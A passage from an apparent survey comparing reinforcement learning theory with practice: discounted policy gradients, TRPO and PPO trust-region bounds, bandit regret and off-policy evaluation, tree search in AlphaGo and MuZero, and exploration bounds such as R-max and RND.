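| b | −1 | 2 | −100 | −99 |

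When γ is 0, only the first reward counts. Action a is best under both this objective and the undiscounted total. The correct gradient is 2p(1 − p), which raises the probability of a. The shortened update also includes the immediate reward of the second choice at full weight, which contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is −2p(1 − p), so the learner chooses a less and less often, and its policy approaches the worst possible one under both objectives. This happens with exact updates, so more data would not help.

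Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 if the episodes are long enough. The failure depends on one weight controlling the policy in several states, which is normal in a neural network. Young and Sutton's learner in the previous section failed for a related reason, because its formula forced different states to share a value.

To find out how well researchers understood the omission, Nota and Thomas examined all eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight implementations leave out the outer factor, but only one of the corresponding papers acknowledges it. Two papers make false statements about the gradient, and four more contain claims that Nota and Thomas consider overstated or misleading. One of the two papers with false statements introduced A3C, a well-known method for playing Atari games,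 and had 2,859 citations as of February 2020.

The theorem in the revised version covers only the plain on-policy update with exact values. It does not automatically apply to methods that replay old data, or to TRPO and PPO, which build a new objective from each batch of data and follow its gradient. Nota and Thomas leave open why methods without the outer factor work so well.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) gives part of an answer by treating the shortened update as a biased estimate of the gradient of the undiscounted total. The bias is at most a constant times 1 − γ. In the two-state example, the change in the first weight is too small by a fraction of exactly 1 − γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99. In the worst-policy example, γ is 0, so the bound allows the largest bias. The constant grows with the number of states and the largest possible return, so the bound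 may be too loose to be of much use for a large problem.

Nota also proves that the usual convergence guarantee holds again if γ rises toward 1 at least as fast as the step size shrinks toward 0. The PPO and TRPO experiments below kept γ fixed at 0.99. Nota adds that standard neural networks rarely satisfy one of the proof's smoothness assumptions.

### From a direction to a safe distance

Even a correct gradient gives only the direction in which to change the policy, not how far to change it. Too large a step can ruin the policy, and the ruined policy then collects the next batch of data. A guarantee of improvement at each step therefore requires a limit on how far the policy moves.

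The derivation starts from the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. An exact identity relates the returns of any two policies:

J(new) = J(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

ρ_new(s) is the discounted number of visits that the new policy makes to state s. The learner has data only from the old policy, so it substitutes ρ_old. This gives the surrogate objective L(new), which has the same value and slope as the true return at the old policy but becomes less accurate as the two policies diverge.

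The surrogate's error can be large enough to miss an improvement entirely, as in the column of cells. Suppose the old policy always moves up, the new one always moves down, and episodes start in cell 1 with γ = 0.9. Under the old policy, only moving down from cell 3 has a positive advantage, equal to 1. The new policy reaches cell 3 after two moves, so the identity gives the correct gain of 0.81. The old policy never reaches cell 3, so the surrogate predicts no gain. In other problems, it can miss a loss.

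Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative policy iteration, which limits this error by mixing policies. At each step the new policy follows a candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first departure from the old policy, because up to that point both policies would have visited the same states. Only later departures cause errors, and the probability of two departures is proportional to α². This gives the bound

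J(new) ≥ L(new) − 2εγα²/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the candidate's largest average advantage in any state, ignoring its sign. The surrogate gain grows with α and the penalty with α², so a small enough step toward a better candidate always improves the policy.

Practitioners rarely use mixtures, because a mixture would have to keep every earlier network. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* extended the bound to any pair of policies. It replaces α with the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and then uses the fact that the square of this difference is at most the KL divergence:

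J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. If the new policy equals the old one, the divergence is zero and both sides equal J(old). A learner that chooses the policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore never does worse than J(old). The proof assumes the learner knows the advantages exactly. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* omits estimation error for simplicity, although Kakade and Langford had included it.

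*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the older method, conservative policy iteration, also still has no version with function approximation that guarantees improvement at each step.

### How small a guaranteed step is

With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, the coefficient C is 39,600. A KL divergence of 0.01, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time, then lowers the guaranteed return by 396. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy's return is between 0 and 100, so the guaranteed return would be negative and every policy would exceed it.

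A learner that always picks the policy with the best guaranteed return has to improve very slowly. Suppose one of two actions always gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and neither affects later states. The learner starts by choosing each action with probability 50%. The first round raises the probability of the better action to 50.13%, and each later round closes about 1/396 of the remaining gap, so reaching 99% takes about 1,550 rounds. Policy iteration would switch to the better action in one round. Progress is this slow even though the surrogate is exact in this problem, because the bound must also hold for the least favorable problem with the same γ and the same largest advantage.

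### What TRPO and PPO do instead

TRPO drops the penalty and instead limits the average KL divergence, to 0.01 in the original experiments. It approximates the surrogate linearly and the divergence quadratically, computes the best step within the limit, and shortens the step if the resulting policy fails a check. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) points out that the best point of a linear objective always lies on the edge of the permitted region, so TRPO tries to take the largest step allowed. This reverses the theory's advice about step size.

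There is little evidence that a limit on the average can replace a limit on the maximum. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* compared the two only on balancing a pole on a cart, with a six-parameter policy. The version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly.

PPO is simpler. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio r between the action's new and old probabilities, and maximizes

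min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ε is now a tolerance, usually 0.2, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. If an action had probability 0.5 and turned out better than average, the objective rewards raising its probability to 0.6 and no further. If it turned out worse than average, the reward for lowering its probability stops at 0.4.

PPO's clipping removes the incentive to move a probability ratio outside the clipping range, but it does not keep the ratio inside. All ratios start at 1, so the first update in each round is the same as it would be without clipping, and it can overshoot. Updates for other actions can also push a ratio out of range. Once a ratio has left the range in the direction that increases the objective, its term has zero gradient and cannot pull it back. *Mirror Learning* (2022) concludes that PPO "violates its very core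 principles" because it fails to limit the size of the update.

The original experiments seemed to show that clipping was essential. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared several objectives on seven simulated-robot tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best adjustable KL penalty 0.74, and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, largely because one task went very badly. The fixed penalty coefficients ranged from 0.3 to 10, whereas the theory's coefficient, in the same units, would be 396 if the largest advantage were 1.

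A later theorem covers an idealized PPO. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), the clipped objective meets the conditions of the mirror learning framework, which guarantees improvement at each step and convergence. But the guarantee assumes that the learner has exact advantages and fully solves each round's problem, whereas real PPO makes a limited number of noisy updates on a small batch.

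### Gradients from 2,000 samples

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested whether PPO and TRPO do what their theory describes. The learners controlled simulated robots and estimated each gradient from about 2,000 moves, a standard number. On the hardest task, a humanoid, the team computed a reference gradient from ten million moves and measured how closely the usual estimates matched its direction.

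The agreement was poor, and it worsened as training went on and as tasks got harder. In some cases the correlation was zero or negative. The learners kept improving anyway. A weak correlation can be enough if errors partly cancel over many updates, but a theorem about exact gradients does not explain their improvement.

The value network estimates returns so that the learner can compute advantages. It predicted its training targets accurately, even for moves it had not seen, but on a walking task its estimates were off from the true values by about 50%. A researcher who watched only its error on those targets would think it was working well. The estimates were still useful, because learners with a value network earned almost ten times as much reward as learners without one.

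Ilyas and colleagues also compared the surrogate with the true reward. The two agreed early in training, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the reward much better. PPO's steps still consistently lowered the reward, so more data alone would not restore the guarantee for PPO.

### Nine details in the code

PPO usually scores higher than TRPO, and many researchers credited the clipping rule. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine other differences in the standard PPO code, including rescaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, choosing the initial weights in a special way and lowering the learning rate over time. They added these details to TRPO, removed them from PPO, and trained at least 80 learners for each result. They also ran PPO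 with the details but without clipping.

| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the implementation details raised scores by 132 to 557 points, while switching between PPO and TRPO with the details held fixed changed them by only 47 to 242 points. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance. This is less clear for the walker, where PPO scored about 15% higher with clipping than without. The comparison also favored the version without clipping, because the team searched for the best combination of details for that version but gave ordinary PPO the standard set.

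Different settings may explain why these scores seem to conflict with the −0.39 in the original experiments. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* removed the clipping and kept the other settings fixed, whereas Engstrom and colleagues retuned the learning rate. The rates they chose for the unclipped policy were five to eight times smaller than for ordinary PPO. A learner without clipping can apparently do well if something else keeps its steps small.

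The team also measured the steps directly. In both versions of PPO, the largest ratio in a batch consistently exceeded the limit of 1.2, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low. The code details are not part of the theory, but they affected this divergence, which is the quantity the theory is about. It peaked halfway through training and then fell in the version with the details, but kept rising in the version without them.

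### More updates for the value network

Wang and colleagues asked why PPO beats the plain policy gradient method if clipping does not keep its ratios in range. On the hopper task, they compared ordinary PPO, which makes ten passes over each batch, with PPO that makes one pass and with the plain method. Only ordinary PPO exceeded the ratio limit, but it scored highest.

Wang and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient method to the value network. Ordinary PPO splits each batch of 2,048 moves into groups of 64 and goes through them ten times, updating the value network 320 times. The plain method updates it once. Wang and colleagues gave the plain method more value updates but kept its single policy update. With 50 or more value updates per batch, it matched PPO on three tasks and beat it on two, the ant and the humanoid.

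Part of the plain method's advantage over PPO on the ant and humanoid tasks comes from PPO's default settings, which suit those tasks badly. PPO did significantly better there once the team used larger groups and fewer passes. The plain method also had a higher learning rate than PPO on four of the five tasks. Each curve averages only five runs. Wang and colleagues limit their conclusion to continuous control and do not extend it to language models.

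The policy gradient theorem assumes that the return has a gradient with respect to the policy's weights. That assumption may fail in many simulated-robot tasks, where a tiny change in the weights can lead to a completely different movement, making the return too jagged to have a gradient.

### Useful design or lucky accident

One reading of this record is that the improvement theorem supplied a good design principle, which is to limit how much the policy changes before the learner collects new data. Most of the successful methods here do that. TRPO limits the divergence explicitly, unclipped PPO needed a low learning rate, and the plain method changes its policy only once per batch.

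The other reading is that the methods work for reasons outside the theorem, such as better value estimates and careful scaling. In an early test, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, an older method that stays closer to the theorem's form because it amounts to using a fixed penalty on the divergence. Only TRPO could learn to hop or walk. The improvement came from replacing the penalty with a limit, which is where TRPO departs from its proof.

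The evidence supports limiting the size of each policy update, and the improvement theorem helped researchers find a workable way to do it. But the theorem does not give a usable limit, and PPO's clipping rule does not enforce one. Performance also depends heavily on choices the theorem does not cover.

Researchers still use the bound to justify new methods. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on language models, starts from the 2015 guarantee, which depends on the largest policy change over all prompts, but limits the average change instead. If a whole answer counts as one action, the model's choice has no effect on the next prompt, and the surrogate is exact apart from estimation error. The case for small steps must then rest on noise in the data or on software that often samples from a slightly different policy than the one it trains. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization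 for Large Language Models* (2026) drops the clipping rule but still describes clipping as an approximate trust region, a zone around the old policy where the surrogate is reliable.

### The four questions for policy gradients

Practitioners do not meet the premises of these guarantees. TRPO replaces the penalty in its theory with a constraint, and the maximum KL divergence with an average. Its theory also ignores errors in the advantage estimates, which can matter a lot when value estimates are off by 50%. Separately, practitioners omit a discount factor that appears in the policy gradient theorem.

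The algorithm in the proof is too slow to use, and none of the three tests ran it with its theoretical coefficient. Methods derived from it are among the most widely used in the field.

Scores usually rise over a whole training run, but this is a weaker result than improvement at every step. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which adds safety limits to TRPO, reports that trust-region steps "usually give monotonic improvements." But Ilyas and colleagues found PPO steps that made the policy worse. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, PPO's scores on the walker and ant tasks fell after two million timesteps.

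The TRPO paper described its approximations, so researchers knew about them from the start. Authors and reviewers largely overlooked the missing discount factor, even though anyone could have compared the code with the formula. Reward curves don't show that PPO's ratios exceed their limit, and Engstrom and colleagues found this only by recording the ratios.

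## Regret bounds for bandits and tree search

Convergence and improvement theorems don't bound how much reward a learner loses before it finds a good policy. Regret bounds do, and they are tightest for bandits, where each decision affects only the immediate reward. Websites and health apps run bandit algorithms on real people, under conditions fairly close to those in the proofs. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo adapted these algorithms to tree search, where the proofs no longer hold.

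### The cost of finding the best arm

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that some regret is unavoidable. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose regret, on every bandit of a given kind, grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of pulls, T. In the long run, such an algorithm has to pull each inferior arm at least about (ln T)/KL times, where KL is the divergence of that arm's rewards from the best arm's. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 60% and another with probability 50%. The divergence is 0.0204, so the algorithm has to pull the second arm about 49 × ln T times. Over a million pulls, that is 677 pulls of the second arm and about 68 in lost reward. An algorithm that stopped testing the apparently worse arm much sooner would risk abandoning the better arm for good, as in the two-armed example from Dann and colleagues.

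UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, achieves this logarithmic growth with a simple rule. After t pulls in total, it gives each arm a score equal to its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. Here is an example after 100 pulls:

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
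|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

UCB1 picks C, the arm with the worst average, because it has pulled C the least. If C's average stays at 0.40, UCB1 pulls C 12 times in a row and then pulls B.

The bonus works as a confidence limit. If an arm's rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution between 0 and 1, its average falls short of the true mean by more than the bonus with probability at most 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million at t = 100. The best arm's score is therefore almost never below its true mean, and UCB1 stops choosing an inferior arm once that arm's bonus is less than half the gap Δ between its mean and the best arm's. This takes about 8 ln t / Δ² pulls of the inferior arm. With a gap of 0.1 and a million pulls in total, the limit is about 11,000 pulls of the worse arm. The limit grows at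 the same rate as the minimum that Lai and Robbins proved, but it is 16 times as large because UCB1's bonus is very cautious.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, explores at random. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean, draws a value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If the rewards in the table are wins and losses, and the algorithm starts with no preference among possible means, it pulls A about three times in four and C about one time in ten.

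For most of its history, Thompson sampling had little theory behind it. Agrawal and Goyal (2011) gave the first proof that its expected regret grows logarithmically. For two arms, their bound is of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Ignoring constants, with a gap Δ of 0.1 and T equal to a million pulls, the first term is 138 and the second is 1,000, so the term that doesn't grow with T dominates. Around the same time, researchers found that Thompson sampling did as well as the best available methods in display advertising and news recommendation.

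### A news page that breaks the premises

The proofs assume that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution and that the learner sees each reward before its next choice. For contextual bandits, they also assume a correct model of how the reward depends on the context. A news site can violate all three assumptions, because interest in a story fades, clicks can arrive after the site has chosen the next story to show, and no one knows exactly how clicks depend on the reader and the story.

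Delayed feedback hurts UCB1 more than Thompson sampling. Suppose a website with the three arms above updates its table only after every 1,000 visitors. UCB1 shows C to all 1,000 because the table doesn't change, while Thompson sampling shows C to about 100. If the averages in the table are right, UCB1 loses 200 clicks and Thompson sampling loses fewer than 40. Agrawal and Goyal mention small regret under delayed feedback as an advantage of Thompson sampling.

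Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed the LinUCB algorithm for the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. It assumes that the chance of a click is a weighted sum of the user's features x, with a separate set of weights for each article. It adds a bonus of α√(xᵀA⁻¹x) to the estimated chance. The matrix A summarizes the users who have already seen the article. If the only feature is the constant 1, the bonus for an article shown n times is α/√(n + 1), much like UCB1's. With more features, the bonus is large for users unlike those who have seen the article.

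In theory, LinUCB's exploration parameter α should be 2.36 for 95% confidence, but Li and colleagues tuned it on one day of traffic because the theoretical value can be too cautious. Their regret bound, which grows roughly as √T, requires a fixed set of articles, whereas Yahoo's editors refreshed the pool every hour. The confidence limit also assumes that clicks are independent given the users' features. LinUCB can undermine that assumption because it uses earlier clicks to choose which users see an article.

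Li and colleagues also tested a version of UCB that ignores user features. Its bonus was α/√n, without the ln t that makes UCB1's bonus grow while an arm goes unused. A good article with an unlucky start could therefore never be shown again, so the logarithmic guarantee no longer holds. This may matter little for an article that is on the page for only a few hours.

The team compared the algorithms on about 36 million recorded visits from one week in May 2009. Each algorithm explored in a learning bucket of traffic, while a deployment bucket always showed the article with the best current estimate. The scores below are click-through rates relative to choosing articles at random. The shared-weights versions add weights common to all articles, so clicks on one article also affect the estimates for others.

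| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Deployment, 1% of data | Learning, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.234 | 1.326 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.354 | 1.569 |
| ε-greedy, separate weights | 1.769 | 1.262 | 1.309 |
| LinUCB, separate weights | 1.795 | 1.382 | 1.647 |
| ε-greedy, shared weights | 1.739 | 1.342 | 1.521 |
| LinUCB, shared weights | 1.730 | 1.482 | 1.663 |

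LinUCB's headline result was a 12.5% gain over ε-greedy without features. Most of the gain came from the features, because ε-greedy with the same features and separate weights was already 10.8% ahead. LinUCB's more careful exploration added only 1.5% to that, and with shared weights it did slightly worse than ε-greedy. Li and colleagues describe the UCB methods as consistently better in deployment, but the full-data figures don't support this, and each figure comes from a single run. UCB methods had a much clearer advantage with scarce data and in the learning bucket, where losses from exploring count toward the score.

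### Checking a policy from logged probabilities

Li and colleagues tested these algorithms on a log in which Yahoo had chosen articles at random, rather than on live visitors. They stepped through the log one visit at a time. If the algorithm picked the article the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the click or its absence. Otherwise they discarded the visit. They proved that the kept visits have the same distribution as a live run, provided that visits are independent and come from one fixed distribution. With K articles, one visit in K is kept on average, so a test on a million visits with 20 articles needs a log of about 20 million.

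A related method works when the logged choices were random but not equally likely, as long as the log records the probability of each choice. Suppose a site shows article A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%, and 5,000 new and 5,000 returning visitors arrive. The operator wants to know what the click rate would have been if the site had shown B to new visitors and A to returning ones. 500 new visitors saw B and clicked 40 times, and 4,500 returning visitors saw A and clicked 270 times. Dividing each click count by the probability of the choice gives 40/0.1 + 270/0.9 = 700 clicks from 10,000 visitors, or 7%.

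This estimate of LinUCB's click-through rate is correct on average even if the operator has no idea why people click and LinUCB's weights are completely wrong. Rawat points out that the logged probability corresponds to the propensity in statistics, the chance that a patient with a given history receives a treatment. Researchers have to estimate the propensity in an observational study, but a website's operator knows it exactly because the site makes the random choices itself.

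Inverse propensity scoring uses one policy's logs to estimate how a new policy would perform. It requires that the logging policy could have taken every action the new policy would take. Rare actions also make the estimate noisy, since a click on an article shown with 1% probability counts as 100 clicks. UCB1's logs are poorly suited to this method because UCB1 chooses without randomness, so they don't show what other choices would have done in the same situation. An operator may therefore prefer Thompson sampling or ε-greedy even where UCB1 has the tighter regret bound.

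### Bandits in health and education

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys deployments that affect people more directly than news pages do. The bandit assumptions fit adaptive experiments best, where an algorithm assigns each new student or patient to one of several treatments. Each decision concerns a different person, so it has little effect on the situation the algorithm faces next.

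Apps that make repeated decisions about the same person fit the bandit model less well, because a bandit algorithm assumes that its choices don't affect future contexts. HeartSteps, for example, sends suggestions to go for a walk, and a badly timed suggestion can lead someone to ignore later ones or delete the app. HeartSteps has also moved from sedentary adults in the Midwest to people with high blood pressure in the Northwest and people with obesity in the Southwest, so what worked in one deployment may not work in the next.

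Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a regret guarantee can still perform very poorly early on, when it has little data. A bound on total regret permits this as long as later decisions are good enough, but those decisions don't help a patient in the first week. Designers often respond by pooling data across users or simplifying the model. They accept biased estimates to make early decisions less erratic.

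### From slot machines to game trees

Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by simulating many continuations of a game and building a tree of the positions it reaches. Kocsis and Szepesvári (*Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, 2006) treated every position in the tree as a separate bandit, where the arms are the available moves and the reward is the outcome of the simulated game. Their algorithm, UCT, uses the UCB1 rule to choose a move at each position on the way down the tree.

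In a tree, the rewards no longer come from a fixed distribution, because the value of a move depends on choices the search makes further down, and those choices change as it learns. Kocsis and Szepesvári argued that a suitably enlarged logarithmic bonus could handle this drift, and that the probability of picking the wrong move would fall to zero.

In experiments on random game trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, UCT found the right move after about as many steps as alpha-beta search, a standard method for games like chess. But the experiments used a different bonus from the one in the theorem, one that decayed with depth.

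Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced a gap in the proof to a lemma that requires a kind of independence that rewards in a tree lack. The argument needed large deviations in regret to be exponentially rare, and earlier work had shown that they are not for UCB, even in ordinary bandits. Shah and colleagues replaced the logarithmic bonus with one proportional to t^(1/4)/√n, where t is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move, and proved that the search converges with this change.

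### A prize behind ten bad moves

UCT can still take extremely long to converge, as Coquelin and Munos (2007) showed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* with a tree where the player can stop or go on at each step. In a tree of depth 10, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9, stopping one step later gives 0.8, and so on down to 0, but going on all ten times gives 1. Early explorations of the best path earn less than stopping at once, so that path looks worse. UCT's exploration bonus is supposed to correct for this, but it shrinks as though the rewards had a fixed distribution, so UCT keeps stopping at once.

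Coquelin and Munos concluded that the number of simulations UCT needs to find the reward of 1 grows as a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)), nearly as tall as the tree is deep. For a larger bonus, √(√t/n), which has the same form as the one in the later convergence proof, they derived a double exponential in the depth.

Their analysis also contained a mistake, which *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected 17 years later. For the larger bonus, the argument works upward from the end of the path and shows that if a position has m visits, the one above it has at least m²/D⁴, where D is the depth. The original analysis started from m = 2, where this bound shrinks at each level instead of growing. Orseau and Munos first showed that visits at least double at each level, and applied the squaring only once m was large enough. The conclusion still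 holds, but with a shorter tower. For UCT at depth 16, the corrected formula gives about 8 × 10¹³ simulations, while an exhaustive search of a binary tree that deep would check 65,536 endings.

They also extended the result to AlphaGo, which DeepMind introduced in 2016. AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, score each move by

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's estimated value, P is the probability that a policy network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move. At depth 20, with c × P equal to 2, the formula of Orseau and Munos requires at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or more than 10⁷⁷. (Their printed example has 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently because they used the natural logarithm where the formula has base 2.)

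The bound assumes that the network gives both moves equal probability, so it does not apply when a well-trained network points the search toward the right path. The strength of these programs therefore depends partly on the network and partly on how rarely real games resemble the misleading tree. If a position did resemble that tree and the network also misjudged it, the search could fail without any outward sign.

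### Explaining AlphaGo's rule, then repairing it

AlphaGo's designers wrote their search rule by hand, drawing only loosely on bandit theory. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the policy that maximizes expected value minus a penalty. The penalty, similar to one in TRPO's theory, is λ times the KL divergence between the network's policy and the new one. As the number of simulations N grows, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the search relies more on its own value estimates and less on the network's policy.

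The approximation is poor when simulations are few. If the target policy stays fixed, the error in any move's probability is at most (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. Go on a 9×9 board has 82 moves including a pass, so the limit is 0.29 after 200 simulations but 0.83 after 16, which guarantees almost nothing about a probability. Grill and colleagues computed the target policy exactly, and their version reliably beat the original, especially with few simulations.

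*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of how search can make a policy worse. Three moves have values 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries the two most probable moves misses the third, so it earns 0. AlphaZero adds random noise to the probabilities to avoid such failures, but the noise can also make the policy worse when the network was already right.

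The repair adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability under the network's policy. The search tries only the n moves with the highest totals, then adds to each total a bonus that rises with the move's value and picks the move with the highest new total. Before the bonus, the top move is exactly a random draw from the network's policy. The bonus can replace it only with a move of equal or higher value, so the search never does worse on average than following the network. In the example, the good move is among the two tried 49% of the time, and a strong enough bonus raises the average reward from 0.2 to 0.49.

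Danihelka and colleagues also changed the search to minimize the regret of its final choice. *Doing Better Than UCT* (Tolpin and Shimony, 2011) had argued that UCB limits the total regret of all its pulls, whereas only the final choice matters in a search because a bad move in a simulation wastes only computing time. The new method divides its simulations into rounds and drops half of the candidate moves after each round, which spreads its effort more evenly than UCB would.

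They tested the repair on MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules of its games. The original failed to learn 9×9 Go with 16 or fewer simulations per move and Ms. Pac-Man with four or fewer, while the new version learned both with two. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, the new version did at least as well as the original. The guarantee assumes that the search evaluates moves correctly, whereas MuZero relies on a network's estimates. Even so, the theory revealed a weakness that strong results with large budgets had hidden, and the repair worked where the theory predicted.

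### The four questions for bandits and search

News sites and adaptive experiments approximately meet some of the bandit assumptions. Tree search violates the assumption of stable rewards by design, because its later choices improve as the search runs. Developers have kept the general form of UCB in both settings, but they tune its bonus on websites, and AlphaGo replaced the bonus entirely.

It is hard to tell whether deployed bandits achieve the promised regret. Gazi and colleagues note that an operator can't observe the true regret, because that requires knowing how well the best policy would have done. Operators can compare click-through rates instead, and logs of randomly chosen actions make those comparisons trustworthy. In games, playing strength is easy to measure, but it isn't evidence that the search has low regret.

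Shah and colleagues published a repair to UCT's convergence proof more than a decade after the original appeared. In the meantime, programs based on tree search beat the best human Go players, and their results did not depend on whether the proof was right.

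## Exploration and sample-complexity bounds

A bandit algorithm can pull any arm at any time. In a longer problem, the learner may need to make twenty correct moves before it reaches an action whose value is uncertain, so a bonus for untried actions, like UCB1's, has to influence the whole sequence of moves. Theorists have had efficient methods for doing this in small problems since 1998. Deep reinforcement learning mostly explores at random, which often works in practice even though it can take exponentially long in theory.

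### Optimism about the unknown

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a very simple version of the idea in *R-max*. The learner keeps a complete model of its environment. In the initial model, every action in every state gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that keeps giving it. The learner plans the best course of action in this model and follows it. Once it has tried an action in a given state often enough, it replaces the model's entry for that pair with what it observed and plans again.

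The column of cells is deterministic, so one try per entry is enough. If the learner starts in cell 1 and goes up, it finds the dead end and sets that entry to 0. The entry for "down from 1" is still at the maximum, so the learner goes down in the next episode. It keeps heading for untried moves until none looks better than the best known route.

The proof relies on the fact that a learner following an optimistic plan will, over the next T steps, either earn close to the best possible reward or have a good chance of trying something unknown. The number of unknown entries is finite, so the second outcome can't recur forever. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average reward comes within 2ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

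Polynomial sample-complexity bounds can still be enormous. R-MAX treats an entry as known only after more than (4NT/ε)³ visits, where N is the number of states and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With three states, T = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 216 million visits per entry, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by eight. The best possible rate, which Steier gives as SAH³/ε² for S states, A actions and H-step episodes, grows only in proportion to the number of states. But with ten million states, three actions and 50-step episodes, it is still almost 4 × 10¹⁴ episodes at a tolerance of 0.1. No algorithm can avoid this growth in general, because a visit to one state gives no information about the others when each has its own table entry.

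Later algorithms replaced the switch from unknown to known with a bonus that shrinks with each try. One method from 2008 adds β/√n to the value of an action that the learner has tried n times, and it has a finite-time guarantee. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that an algorithm whose bonus is never more than β/n explores too little to have a PAC guarantee. After 10,000 tries, the first bonus is β/100, while the second is at most β/10,000.

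### Counting screens that never repeat

Counts are of little use in a video game, where almost every screen is new and has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced them with pseudo-counts. They trained a model that gives each screen a probability ρ, and computed the probability ρ′ that it would give the same screen after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count is

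ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing a screen once more raises the model's probability for it from 1% to 1.1%, the model has already learned a lot about such screens, and the pseudo-count is about 10. A rise from 1% to 2% gives a pseudo-count of about 1.

When the model is a table of frequencies, pseudo-counts equal real counts, so the older guarantees still hold. Bellemare and colleagues expected similar proofs for richer models but did not supply any. In a test on the game Freeway, pseudo-counts grew in proportion to real counts on average but were only a fraction of their size. The team chose the bonus weight β by trial.

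Pseudo-counts still worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards on which most earlier programs had scored close to zero. A DQN learner using them consistently got through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) dropped counting. They fixed one network at random weights and trained a second network to predict its output on the screens the learner visited. The bonus, known as RND, is the prediction error, which tends to be large on unfamiliar screens. Earlier bonuses had rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, so a learner could get stuck watching unpredictable static. RND avoids this because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same screen. Added to PPO, RND often found 22 of the 24 rooms, though it used nearly two billion frames.

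RND became the most popular exploration method, but *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that nobody knows how fast RND's bonus shrinks with repeated visits. It is therefore impossible to say which side of Kolter and Ng's result RND falls on. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) offers a variant whose bonus can be analyzed, but the analysis assumes that the target outputs for different states are independent. The paper notes that this assumption may not hold when a network produces the outputs.

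### Sixty games instead of one

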